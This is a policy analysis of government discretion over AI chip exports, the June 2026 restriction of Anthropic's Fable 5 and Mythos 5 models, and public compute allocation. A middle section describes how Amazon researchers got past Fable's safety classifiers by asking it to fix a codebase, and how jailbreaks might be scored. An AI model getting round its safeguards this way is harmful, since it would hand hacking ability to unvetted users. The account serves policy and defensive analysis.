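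David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, opposed the bill. ArcaMax reports that he endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States favourably against China. A president who can quickly approve or refuse sales has more to offer in negotiations, but that flexibility also makes a licence valuable to anyone who can influence the president. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s, but that he himself advised against it.

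Committee staff could probably manage the workload, since BIS approved 21 applications in about 22 weeks, or roughly one a week. A more serious objection is that companies could lobby members of Congress to block a competitor's sale, much as donations to senators seem to have helped applicants for tariff exemptions. Requiring BIS to publish its reasons after a short delay would expose favouritism with less risk of such lobbying, though the reasons would come too late to stop a dangerous shipment.

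### Closing the rental route

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia could often rent the same computing power from a data centre owned by someone else. Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models this way. BIS's refusal of their orders for chips in South-East Asia therefore did more to keep them from owning chips there than from using them.

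A rule that took effect on 19 November requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre, or several linked ones, will supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP, according to MeriTalk. That is about 760 H200s, roughly a hundredth of what one company could buy for use in China under the unpublished cap. Counting linked data centres together makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting an order. The licence requirement still depends on what the exporter knows, so the rule also makes suppliers and data centres investigate their customers.

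The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they file reports. This favours American cloud companies, but any of them can qualify, whereas the UAE rule exempts eight by name. The rule quickly disrupted contracts and shipments. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, and that Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments because the rule also covers chips they make for Chinese designers.

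BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Moving the drafting away from Commerce reduces the influence of a department that critics consider too close to Nvidia. But Treasury, the Council and Commerce all answer to the president, so the move offers little protection against pressure from the White House.

### Records that could settle the question

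Twenty-one approvals are too few to analyse statistically, so investigators need the files on them. Mast's committee scheduled a closed-door session with Huang for 1 December and questioned Teter on 2 December. It also asked Kessler to testify in early December, but he had not publicly agreed by 20 November. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had agreed to brief the Senate Banking Committee, but the date was not final.

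The origin of the 75,000 limit would be especially revealing. If analysts derived it from an estimate of military risk and applied it to everyone, it was a reasonable rule that BIS should have published. If it first appeared in comments from Nvidia or its customers, investigators should ask why officials accepted it. They could compare the draft conditions with the companies' edits and the final text to see which edits officials kept.

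For each licence, the most useful records are the staff recommendation, the views of other agencies and any written reason for overruling them. If staff warned that an installer had an empty office, and a senior official approved the sale without explanation soon after a call from Nvidia, that would be strong evidence of favouritism. If the official had instead required another installer and an inspection, the same call would look much less suspicious. Tencent's file should show whether anyone considered its place on the Pentagon's list. Processing times for similar Nvidia and AMD applications would help show whether officials hurried everyone or only Nvidia.

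For Megaspeed, investigators need to know when each department proposed the listing and why Commerce waited. They also need the files on DeepSeek and CXMT. If Commerce delayed all three listings because of trade talks, Nvidia probably benefited from a wider policy. If officials were ready to list Megaspeed and stopped after hearing from Teter, the case for capture would be much stronger.

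## Can urgent risks be handled without wide discretion?

The Commerce Department took 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed, but in June 2026 it took about a day to force two of the most capable AI models offline. Defenders of individual judgment can point to that speed. No published rule covered a public AI model that might help foreign spies break into computers, and writing one first would have delayed action by months. But officials restricted one company's products with no end date, then decided which organisations could have one of them back. An emergency may justify some of these powers but not all of them.

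### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. A week before the release, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models before releasing them. The order explicitly avoided a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

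On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public comment, and the government does not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule. This much broader letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

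| Date | What Commerce did | Effect on Fable 5 | Effect on Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for all foreign persons | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Exempted organisations named in an annex, and Anthropic's foreign employees | Still off | Back for approved organisations |
| 30 June | Withdrew the licence requirement | Back for the public from 1 July | No licence needed, but Anthropic still coordinated with the government on adding partners |

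The first letter applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In the second, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of exempt organisations "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports. In the third, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Fable, Mythos and "future models", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce could reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald.

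### The security case

Anthropic had said that models of Fable 5's class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. If Fable 5's safeguards failed, the public would have the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials. A White House official told POLITICO that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and believed it had "proof".

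Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models' capabilities, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that the government also needed time, perhaps a few weeks, to harden its own national security systems. These concerns are a reasonable argument for acting before the evidence is complete, because the government can restore access to a model within hours but cannot recover secrets that a foreign intelligence service has stolen.

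Officials also doubted Anthropic's control over who used Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a list of 111 trusted organisations that the administration had approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports identified as the South Korean company, denied any link to China. The National Security Agency had reportedly pushed for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

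The administration says it tried persuasion before imposing export controls on Anthropic. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials spent hours urging the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model and work with them on a fix. Amodei defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, but did not commit to withdrawing it. One official called the controls "a last resort". A person close to Anthropic denied that anyone had offered to work with the company, and said the White House gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and did not describe the threat.

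### A narrow flaw or a broken safeguard?

Anthropic argued that the flaw was too small to justify the response. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. No developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

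Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic stood to benefit from these results. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

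The main disagreement is over what one bypass implies about the other safeguards. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and said the bypass unblocked only requests within that margin. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to the model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). These accounts contradict each other, and the government has not published the National Security Agency's assessment.

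The eventual fix fits Anthropic's account better. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. If the bypass had defeated every safeguard, officials would presumably have wanted more than a patch for one technique, though they also obtained promises of wider cooperation. This doesn't prove that they were wrong to worry on 12 June, when they knew less.

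A bypass of Fable's safeguards also does little to explain why the order banned Mythos 5, whose users were already vetted and had a model with fewer safeguards. Concern about China's access through one of those users would explain the Mythos 5 ban better, but Commerce could have required Anthropic to remove the suspected user instead of cutting off all of them.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. Neither had been the basis for an order like this before.

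Lawyers doubt that someone who sends a question to a model on an American server has received an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

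US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival with enough of those answers can train a copy of the model. The regulations offer little support for that argument, because they exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program.

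The military-intelligence regulation also applies only to particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas the letter covered Canadians and Britons too. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still considers the legal framework "facially plausible". A model's answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as technology. But Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was what was in dispute.

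Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. Unlike licence applications, is-informed letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler also said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce.

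Kessler's answer may not settle whether Commerce followed the proper procedure. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans had already asked whether it had used the interagency and public notice process that they said the law requires for emerging technologies. An exemption for is-informed letters would not necessarily remove the requirement to follow that process.

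### Amazon and the question of motive

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so harming the company would have been an expensive way to gain an advantage. Amazon also develops competing AI models and sells Anthropic computing power. Accounts differ on how its report reached the government. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy raised the flaw during a call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told POLITICO that the company was responding to a request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Nothing public shows that Amazon asked for export controls.

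In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026), of the Special Competitive Studies Project, treats the episode as capture because a competitor's private claim led to a decision made in private. The public evidence does not establish capture, because nobody has shown the intent it requires and the White House says the National Security Agency checked the claim. Rasser's stronger objections are that no independent body validated the claim and no public record explained the decision.

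Retaliation is another possible motive. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. David Sacks, who had earlier accused Anthropic of trying to capture regulators by spreading fear, said the old disputes had nothing to do with the decision.

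The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, and the White House restricted OpenAI's next model during that time. Both facts are evidence against the view that officials were simply trying to ruin Anthropic. Hostility toward the company could still have made them less patient on the first afternoon, but no public document shows that it did.

### OpenAI's partner list

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which describes this as the first such request before a launch. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was OpenAI's strongest model for cybersecurity. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved and that OpenAI did not name them.

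OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent names to the government and received feedback. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) rejects such a process as a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders who need them.

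Altman's distinction matters because a developer can start with 20 customers to test its safeguards without any official choosing the 20. If officials choose the customers, early access becomes a favour they can grant, and a security company on the list gets a better tool than its competitors. An excluded company might not know whether OpenAI left it out or an official removed it.

The informal approach did less immediate damage than the order to Anthropic, because it delayed a launch rather than cutting off existing customers. But it was harder to challenge because OpenAI had no order to contest, whereas Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June letter (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's consent was also not entirely free. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

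OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the government. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) notes that Altman did not say what the changes were. So other developers could not learn from the episode what their own models would have to do to pass.

### Published triggers and equal treatment

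An emergency rule could state in advance what would justify a restriction. One possible basis is a scoring system for jailbreaks that Anthropic has begun drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The system would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it.

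Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score fairly high on the last, since asking a model to fix code takes little specialist knowledge. The result would depend on how the drafters combined the scores. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a technique counts as severe under the draft only if it goes beyond widely available tools or greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. Under that test, Amazon's report would probably not have justified a shutdown unless the National Security Agency had found something worse.

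Published triggers would also have forced officials to say which criterion Fable met. But Anthropic helped write these triggers, and companies that write the test for their own products can make it too lenient. Officials would still have to judge whether a flaw met the criterion, so triggers would leave less to dispute but wouldn't remove discretion.

A trigger based on what a model can do would have helped earlier. The government knew about Fable before 9 June, and Anthropic says officials did not object to its release. If Commerce had published a capability threshold and the tests that safeguards must pass, both sides could have argued about the model before it had public users. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical limits through an existing holding category for newly controlled items.

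Equal treatment would have required officials to test other models in the same way. If finding those vulnerabilities was enough to justify a ban, GPT-5.5 and several other models should have gone offline too. The government's reasonable answer was that bypassing safeguards matters more when the underlying model is more powerful. An official told Axios that no other model then surpassed the level set by Mythos, and that any model at that level would need to go through the administration.

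By that standard, officials had some reason to act on GPT-5.6 as well. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, on one test of hacking ability. Roytburg and Nolan judged it slightly behind Mythos 5. A published threshold would have settled whether it was close enough. If it was, equal treatment would have meant the same procedure for both companies, including the right to see the evidence and fix the problem before losing access.

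### Expiry and review after the event

Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review of any credible and acute threat, followed by a temporary order and a written finding within 30 days. Orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. The 30-day limit alone would not have brought Fable back sooner, because the order lasted only 18 days. The 72-hour review could have made a larger difference, but if officials had to finish it before restricting anything, Fable would have stayed online over the weekend, which is a serious drawback if the security case was right.

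An alternative is to let officials suspend a model immediately, but for only 72 hours unless an independent evaluator confirms the threat. Under that rule, Fable would have returned on the evening of Monday 15 June, the day Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce, unless the evaluator had confirmed a specific danger by then. Rasser says CAISI had roughly 30 staff but argues that it could check one claim quickly using results from earlier tests of the same model.

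An expiry date would also have changed the bargaining. Under an order with no end date, Anthropic lost customers every extra day, while officials lost comparatively little, so the company had a strong reason to offer whatever might end the order. It made commitments covering future models and promised dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and nobody has shown that officials demanded it. With a deadline, Anthropic could have fixed the reported flaw and waited. But Lutnick could have sent an identical letter every three days, so a renewal should require new evidence and the agreement of someone outside Commerce.

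The written finding could also have led to a smaller restriction. Rasser suggests a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and emergency orders only for acute threats. Anthropic's new classifier is roughly what this approach would have required for a narrow jailbreak. Under the same approach, officials who believed the flaw was worse could have limited Fable's cybersecurity functions while they investigated, and hundreds of millions of people could have kept using it for other work.

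Review after the event would not have restored access sooner, but it would not have delayed the emergency response either. Congress could require Commerce to give an inspector general the bypass report, the National Security Agency's assessment and every message about the decision within 30 days, then publish an unclassified account. Legion's lawsuit is a less reliable check, because Commerce withdrew the order a week after the company sued and a court may decide there is nothing left to rule on. An inspector general could still find out whether officials had tested any other company's model before they sent the letter.

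## How public computing time is shared out

Requests for public computing time are rarely urgent, so the programmes that grant it can publish their criteria and give experts weeks to read each proposal. Most set a categorical rule for who may apply, then judge each proposal individually. This makes it fairly hard to favour an applicant during scoring. Officials and companies have more freedom beforehand, when they set the priorities, and afterwards, when they decide who gets which machine and for how long.

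### From request to award

The NAIRR pilot began in January 2024 and connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for applicants. The project must involve AI, finish within 12 months and produce open results, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Only a few resources have citizenship requirements. An official can check most of these conditions without judging the research.

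The request runs to three pages, with roughly one on the scientific goal and one on the computing the project needs. At least two people review each request. They consider how well it fits the programme's focus areas, how ready and experienced the team is, whether the method is feasible, whether the project needs these resources, and whether the estimate is justified.

The estimate is the easiest of these to check. If a team plans 40 training runs and earlier tests took 500 GPU hours each (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour), it needs 20,000 GPU hours, and any reader can see that a request for 60,000 is too high. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, tell applicants to imagine the reviewer grading a maths problem. One of their "excellent" examples puts the cost of using an OpenAI model at $1,335 a month, although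 the prices and quantities it gives come to $1,375. The $40 error hardly matters, but an outsider can find it from the request alone, which isn't possible with a judgment about scientific merit.

When a proposal has only two reviewers, each has a large effect on its average score. On a ten-point scale, a friend who adds two points raises the average by one point with two reviewers, but by only 0.4 with five. Honest disagreement also matters more with fewer reviewers. Suppose one proposal deserves one point more than another, and reviewers are typically off by a point. The weaker proposal gets the higher average about 16 percent of the time with two reviewers each, compared with about 6 percent with five. Goldberg and colleagues showed in their work on partial lotteries that a single friendly reviewer can be valuable even when the final choice is partly random.

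When the NAIRR Pilot first called for proposals in 2024, it told applicants that staff from participating sites would read their requests. It has since recruited volunteer reviewers through an application process. This widens the pool beyond people who run the machines, but whoever assigns volunteers to proposals still has some influence over the scores.

A proposal can win reviewers' approval and still not receive an award. When the pilot announced its first 35 projects in May 2024, reviewers had approved of 50, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The head of the National Science Foundation (NSF) said there were not enough resources for all of them. Somebody therefore had to choose among good proposals, or let the choice depend on which machines had room. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas,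 2025) reports that the pilot had received more than 600 requests by April 2025 and approved 350. That is just under 60 percent, although some of the other requests may still have been waiting for a decision.

Rejected applicants have no obvious way to appeal, since the six published steps from proposal to progress report don't include an appeal. They can submit another proposal at any time, which may bring new reviewers but doesn't oblige anyone to explain the first decision.

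### Who sets the priorities

According to the NAIRR Pilot's description of its governance, a programme office staffed by federal agencies sets the policies for allocating resources, and a working group runs the reviews. The focus areas have changed several times. The first call gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The next call, described in Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, opened in May 2024 and named particular fields, including AI safety, cancer treatment, farming, manufacturing and climate. By September 2025 the programme had replaced these with broader aims, such as using AI to automate research, combining AI with simulations, and improving the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI.

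A new administration may lawfully prefer different research, but the change also affected how much reviewers could decide. A climate project clearly qualified under the 2024 list. Under the 2025 list, it might qualify as scientific discovery, or a reviewer might treat it as one of the "other projects" that the programme considers only secondarily. Reviewers could disagree about this in good faith, and a biased one could exploit the ambiguity. A narrow list reduces that problem but gives universities and companies more reason to lobby for their own fields to be included.

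### Private providers in the room

After the reviews, a committee matches the selected projects with resources. Every organisation that supplies resources, including private companies, has a representative on the committee. The companies are there partly out of practical need, since they know what their systems can do and when they have room. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the private partners. Anyone who wants a commercial cloud service has to let companies see the proposal, and some of those companies may be competitors or hope to gain a customer.

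The committee can also change the amount or type of resource, because reviewers suggested it or because a machine is full. An official could hide a favour more easily in such a change than in a decision to approve or refuse. Suppose two laboratories each request 50,000 GPU hours, and one gets 45,000 while the other gets 20,000. Both count as successful applicants, so the difference would not appear in any success rate.

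Companies have the most influence over the largest awards, which Antypas describes as collaborations with industry and the Department of Energy. At the end of March 2025, 266 projects were using resources supported by government agencies and 172 were using resources supported by industry, with some using both. The companies contribute voluntarily and can stop. In January 2026, the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all "on pause". Relying on donations gives the programme a reason to keep its donors happy, even if they ask for nothing.

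The pilot's Deep Partnerships route gives companies a larger role, working closely with the selected teams. Each partnership has its own topics, deadlines and review schedule. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in Azure cloud credits for research on drugs, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. Applications closed on 15 September 2025 and projects were due to start on 1 October, which left about two weeks to choose them.

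A company that will spend months working with a team has a legitimate interest in which team it gets. It may also prefer researchers who could become customers or employees. Microsoft would be free to choose the recipients if it gave away the same credits on its own. But an award made through a national programme looks like a public judgment of merit, so the programme should at least record whether the company or the reviewers preferred each winner.

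### The new operations centre

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) to run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). The centre is meant to turn the NAIRR pilot into a permanent service. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which invited bids for the centre, gives the winner 12 months to submit a plan for handling allocations and 24 months to complete any handover from the pilot's teams. How NAIRR allocates computing time could therefore change considerably by late 2028.

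SDSC and TACC already operate machines in the pool. In the January 2026 list of government-supported resources, they had 744 of the 1,360 H100-class Nvidia chips. Researchers at their universities, the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin, can also apply for time. NSF could hardly have avoided this overlap, because few organisations without such machines would know how to run the service. The centre will not buy or run the main machines, or hold the competitions that decide which resources join. But if it takes over reviewing or matching, someone else should handle requests from these two universities.

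NSF also requires a forum of NAIRR users that is independent of the centre and elects its own chair and board. The forum could complain about unfair treatment, but its members will mostly be people who already have access. The new website must show usage by scientific field and institution. NSF suggests that the centre measure the number of users, their geographic spread, and results such as patents and startups. These measures would show the programme's reach, but not whom it turned away.

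### British applicants who judge each other

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives out time on national supercomputers, mainly Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It offers several routes, each with its own limit. The table combines figures from Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the national research funder, and Sovereign AI is a government fund for startups.

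| Route | Who may apply | Most GPU hours per project or company |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other UK organisations | 10,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | 20,000 |
| AI Open Access | UK organisations with projects in priority areas | 1.4 million |
| Sovereign AI | "Strategically significant" AI startups | 1 million |

UKRI says officials quickly review Rapid Access applications each week and aim to provide access within two weeks. This seems sensible for small awards. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU hour, 20,000 hours would be worth $50,000, so a long review could easily cost more than the computing time it protected.

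The largest open awards would be worth $3.5 million at the same price, and their safeguards are more elaborate. The 2026 round offered up to 8 million GPU hours, according to its guidance, *AI open access call* (2026). That was enough for 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. Applicants had to review up to five of each other's proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their chance of an award. UKRI also used this method, called distributed peer review, in an earlier round for medium-sized projects.

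Applicants who judge their competitors have a reason to mark them down. UKRI deals with this by dividing applicants into pools, each with its own share of the GPU hours, and arranging the scoring so that applicants cannot affect the ranking of their own proposals. Trading favours is still possible, but difficult. If each applicant reviews five of 50 proposals chosen at random, two friends who have agreed to praise each other's work have only about a 1 percent chance of both being assigned the other's proposal. In a small field, however, a reviewer may recognise a colleague's work without any agreement.

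The reviews place each proposal in one of three tiers. The top tier gets priority, and the programme draws lots where necessary to decide among proposals in the top and middle tiers. An official who wanted to help a friend would have to influence several reviewers and perhaps a draw.

But the officials keep the final decision. They can modify the assessment process as needed, and the guidance says only that middle-tier projects "may be recommended" through the draw, which does not commit officials to accepting the result. They also set each pool's budget. If they fixed the budgets and the method of the draw before seeing any scores, and explained in writing every departure from the result, they could still correct mistakes but would have fewer ways to hide a favour.

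Officials can also pause a project's access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". A government that needs a supercomputer to model an epidemic should not have to wait for other research to finish. The guidance says officials will give as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling, but it does not define a high priority project. An official who could not get a friend's project through peer review might therefore be able to help the friend later by pausing someone else's project.

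### Startups the government selects

Sovereign AI leaves more to judgment. It offers startups up to 1 million GPU hours each, and eight awards of that size would equal the whole budget of the 2026 open call. To qualify, a startup must do substantial AI research in the UK. The fund then considers the startup's strategic relevance to the country, growth prospects, computing needs, and the quality and ambition of its technology. The fund's broad focus areas include health, new kinds of models, and technology with both civilian and military uses.

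The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes the fund as acting like a state-backed venture capital firm, moving fast and cutting red tape. The fund buys shares in some of the companies it supports and can also give them computing time. This creates a conflict of interest even if every official is honest, because free computing time makes the government's shares more valuable. Giving that time to a rival that might use it better brings the fund no such benefit unless it also owns shares in the rival.

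Governments can have good reasons to choose companies directly. Training a large model can require hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, and dividing that time equally among 50 startups might leave none with enough to finish one. A government may also want a domestic supplier for security reasons, and scientists reviewing each other's proposals are not well placed to judge that need. But "strategic relevance" could describe most promising AI companies, so a rejected startup would find it hard to show that it deserved the place more than a company with connections in the ministry.

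British subsidy law limits how much computing time an official can give a favoured company in the open call. Computing time can cover up to 70 percent of the eligible costs of industrial research at a small company, or 60 percent at a medium-sized one. A small company with a £1 million project must pay at least £300,000 itself. For product development closer to the market, the limits fall to 45 and 35 percent. The limits also make it less attractive to invent a project just to obtain computing time, but they give an advantage to companies that already have money.

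### Do neutral rules favour incumbents?

Critics argue that eligibility rules can favour established institutions without naming any. In the NAIRR pilot, 69 percent of requests came from R1 universities, the American category for those that do the most research, according to *One Year In*, a report by OpenMined, one of the pilot's private partners. Other universities and colleges made 22 percent of requests and non-profit organisations 5 percent. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) covers national computing resources before NAIRR and reports that R1 universities had about 71 percent of users and roughly three-quarters of computing time from 2014 to 2023.

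R1 universities made 69 percent of the requests, so they would win 69 percent of the awards if every group had the same success rate. These figures therefore do not show that reviewers favoured large universities. R1 universities also employ a large share of the people who do this kind of research. If the rules contribute to the imbalance, they probably do so mainly by discouraging applications, which a record of approvals alone would not show.

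The rule that applicants must use an institutional email address seems fairly harmless. A small teaching college can meet it as easily as Stanford can, and it gives the programme an organisation to contact if someone misuses a machine. But it excludes independent researchers and people between jobs, some of whom do good work. A programme could let them apply through a sponsoring university or non-profit.

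Expecting applicants to have funding already is more of a problem. The NAIRR Pilot said in 2024 that it expected applicants to have money for the research, and it opened the call to small businesses only if they had federal grants. A researcher who lost one competition could therefore lose access to another. The same rule can also exclude more people when fewer grants are awarded. Allen and Taufer report that NSF funded 19 percent of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26 percent, and made about 20 percent fewer new grants.

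Defenders of the rule can reply that computing time is useless to a team that cannot pay anyone to use it. The rule is also less strict than it first appears, since by 2026 the instructions allowed applicants to cite money from their own institution, and some commercial organisations could be eligible. Being able to cite institutional money helps a professor with a salary and two students, but it is much less help to one who teaches four courses at a college and has no research budget.

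Experience requirements probably favour incumbents most, because someone who has never had a large machine will struggle to prove they can manage one. NAIRR reviewers look for teams that have worked at a similar scale, and the British open call scores previous use of AI chips. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Running four GPUs continuously, it would take 17 months to use 50,000 GPU hours, the smallest award in the British call.

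The best reply is to let newcomers gain the experience. NAIRR's Start-Up route offers up to three months on one resource, with a short online form and a decision within two weeks. UKRI's Gateway route in Britain is also meant partly for first-time users. The earlier medium-sized route, announced in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, was open to people without a previous award but treated their first month as a trial. They would receive the rest of their time only after showing that their project worked at scale, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU hours.

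A small first award is a better test of applicants than their employer's reputation, because anyone eligible can get one and the results are easy to examine. But a NAIRR newcomer may wait two weeks for a start-up award, use it for three months and then wait up to three months for a decision on a full award, which can add up to more than half a year. Teams that already have a full award can ask for an expansion through a faster review. Judging a trial by the hours a team uses also rewards waste, since an inefficient program will reach 10,000 hours sooner than an efficient one.

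Advantages outside the application process may matter more than any of these rules. Allen and Taufer found that median spending on computing research was $6.1 million at R1 universities in states that NSF supports because they win less research funding, compared with $14.9 million at R1 universities elsewhere. Richer universities can give researchers time away from teaching and hire staff to help write proposals, and the grants they win help pay for the next round of proposals. The new regional computing hubs that NSF plans to connect with NAIRR could help poorer institutions more than another change to the application form.

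This kind of advantage is not in itself capture or patronage, and the remedies differ. Training and small first awards can help a college that does not know how to apply, but they would not stop an official from approving a friend's proposal.

### Data that could expose patronage

Researchers could detect favouritism in the American tariff exemptions partly because the government published the requests it refused as well as those it granted. NAIRR publishes the lead researcher, institution, title, abstract and resources for each award, so outsiders can see who received awards but cannot compare them with applicants who were refused. The table lists records that would make this comparison possible.

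| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Every request, including refusals, with the type of institution and region | Connected applicants succeeding more often |
| Review scores beside final decisions | Officials passing over better proposals |
| GPU hours requested and awarded | Some applicants getting full awards while similar ones get cuts |
| Reviewers' and providers' conflicts of interest, and who stepped aside | People helping colleagues, customers or their own employer |
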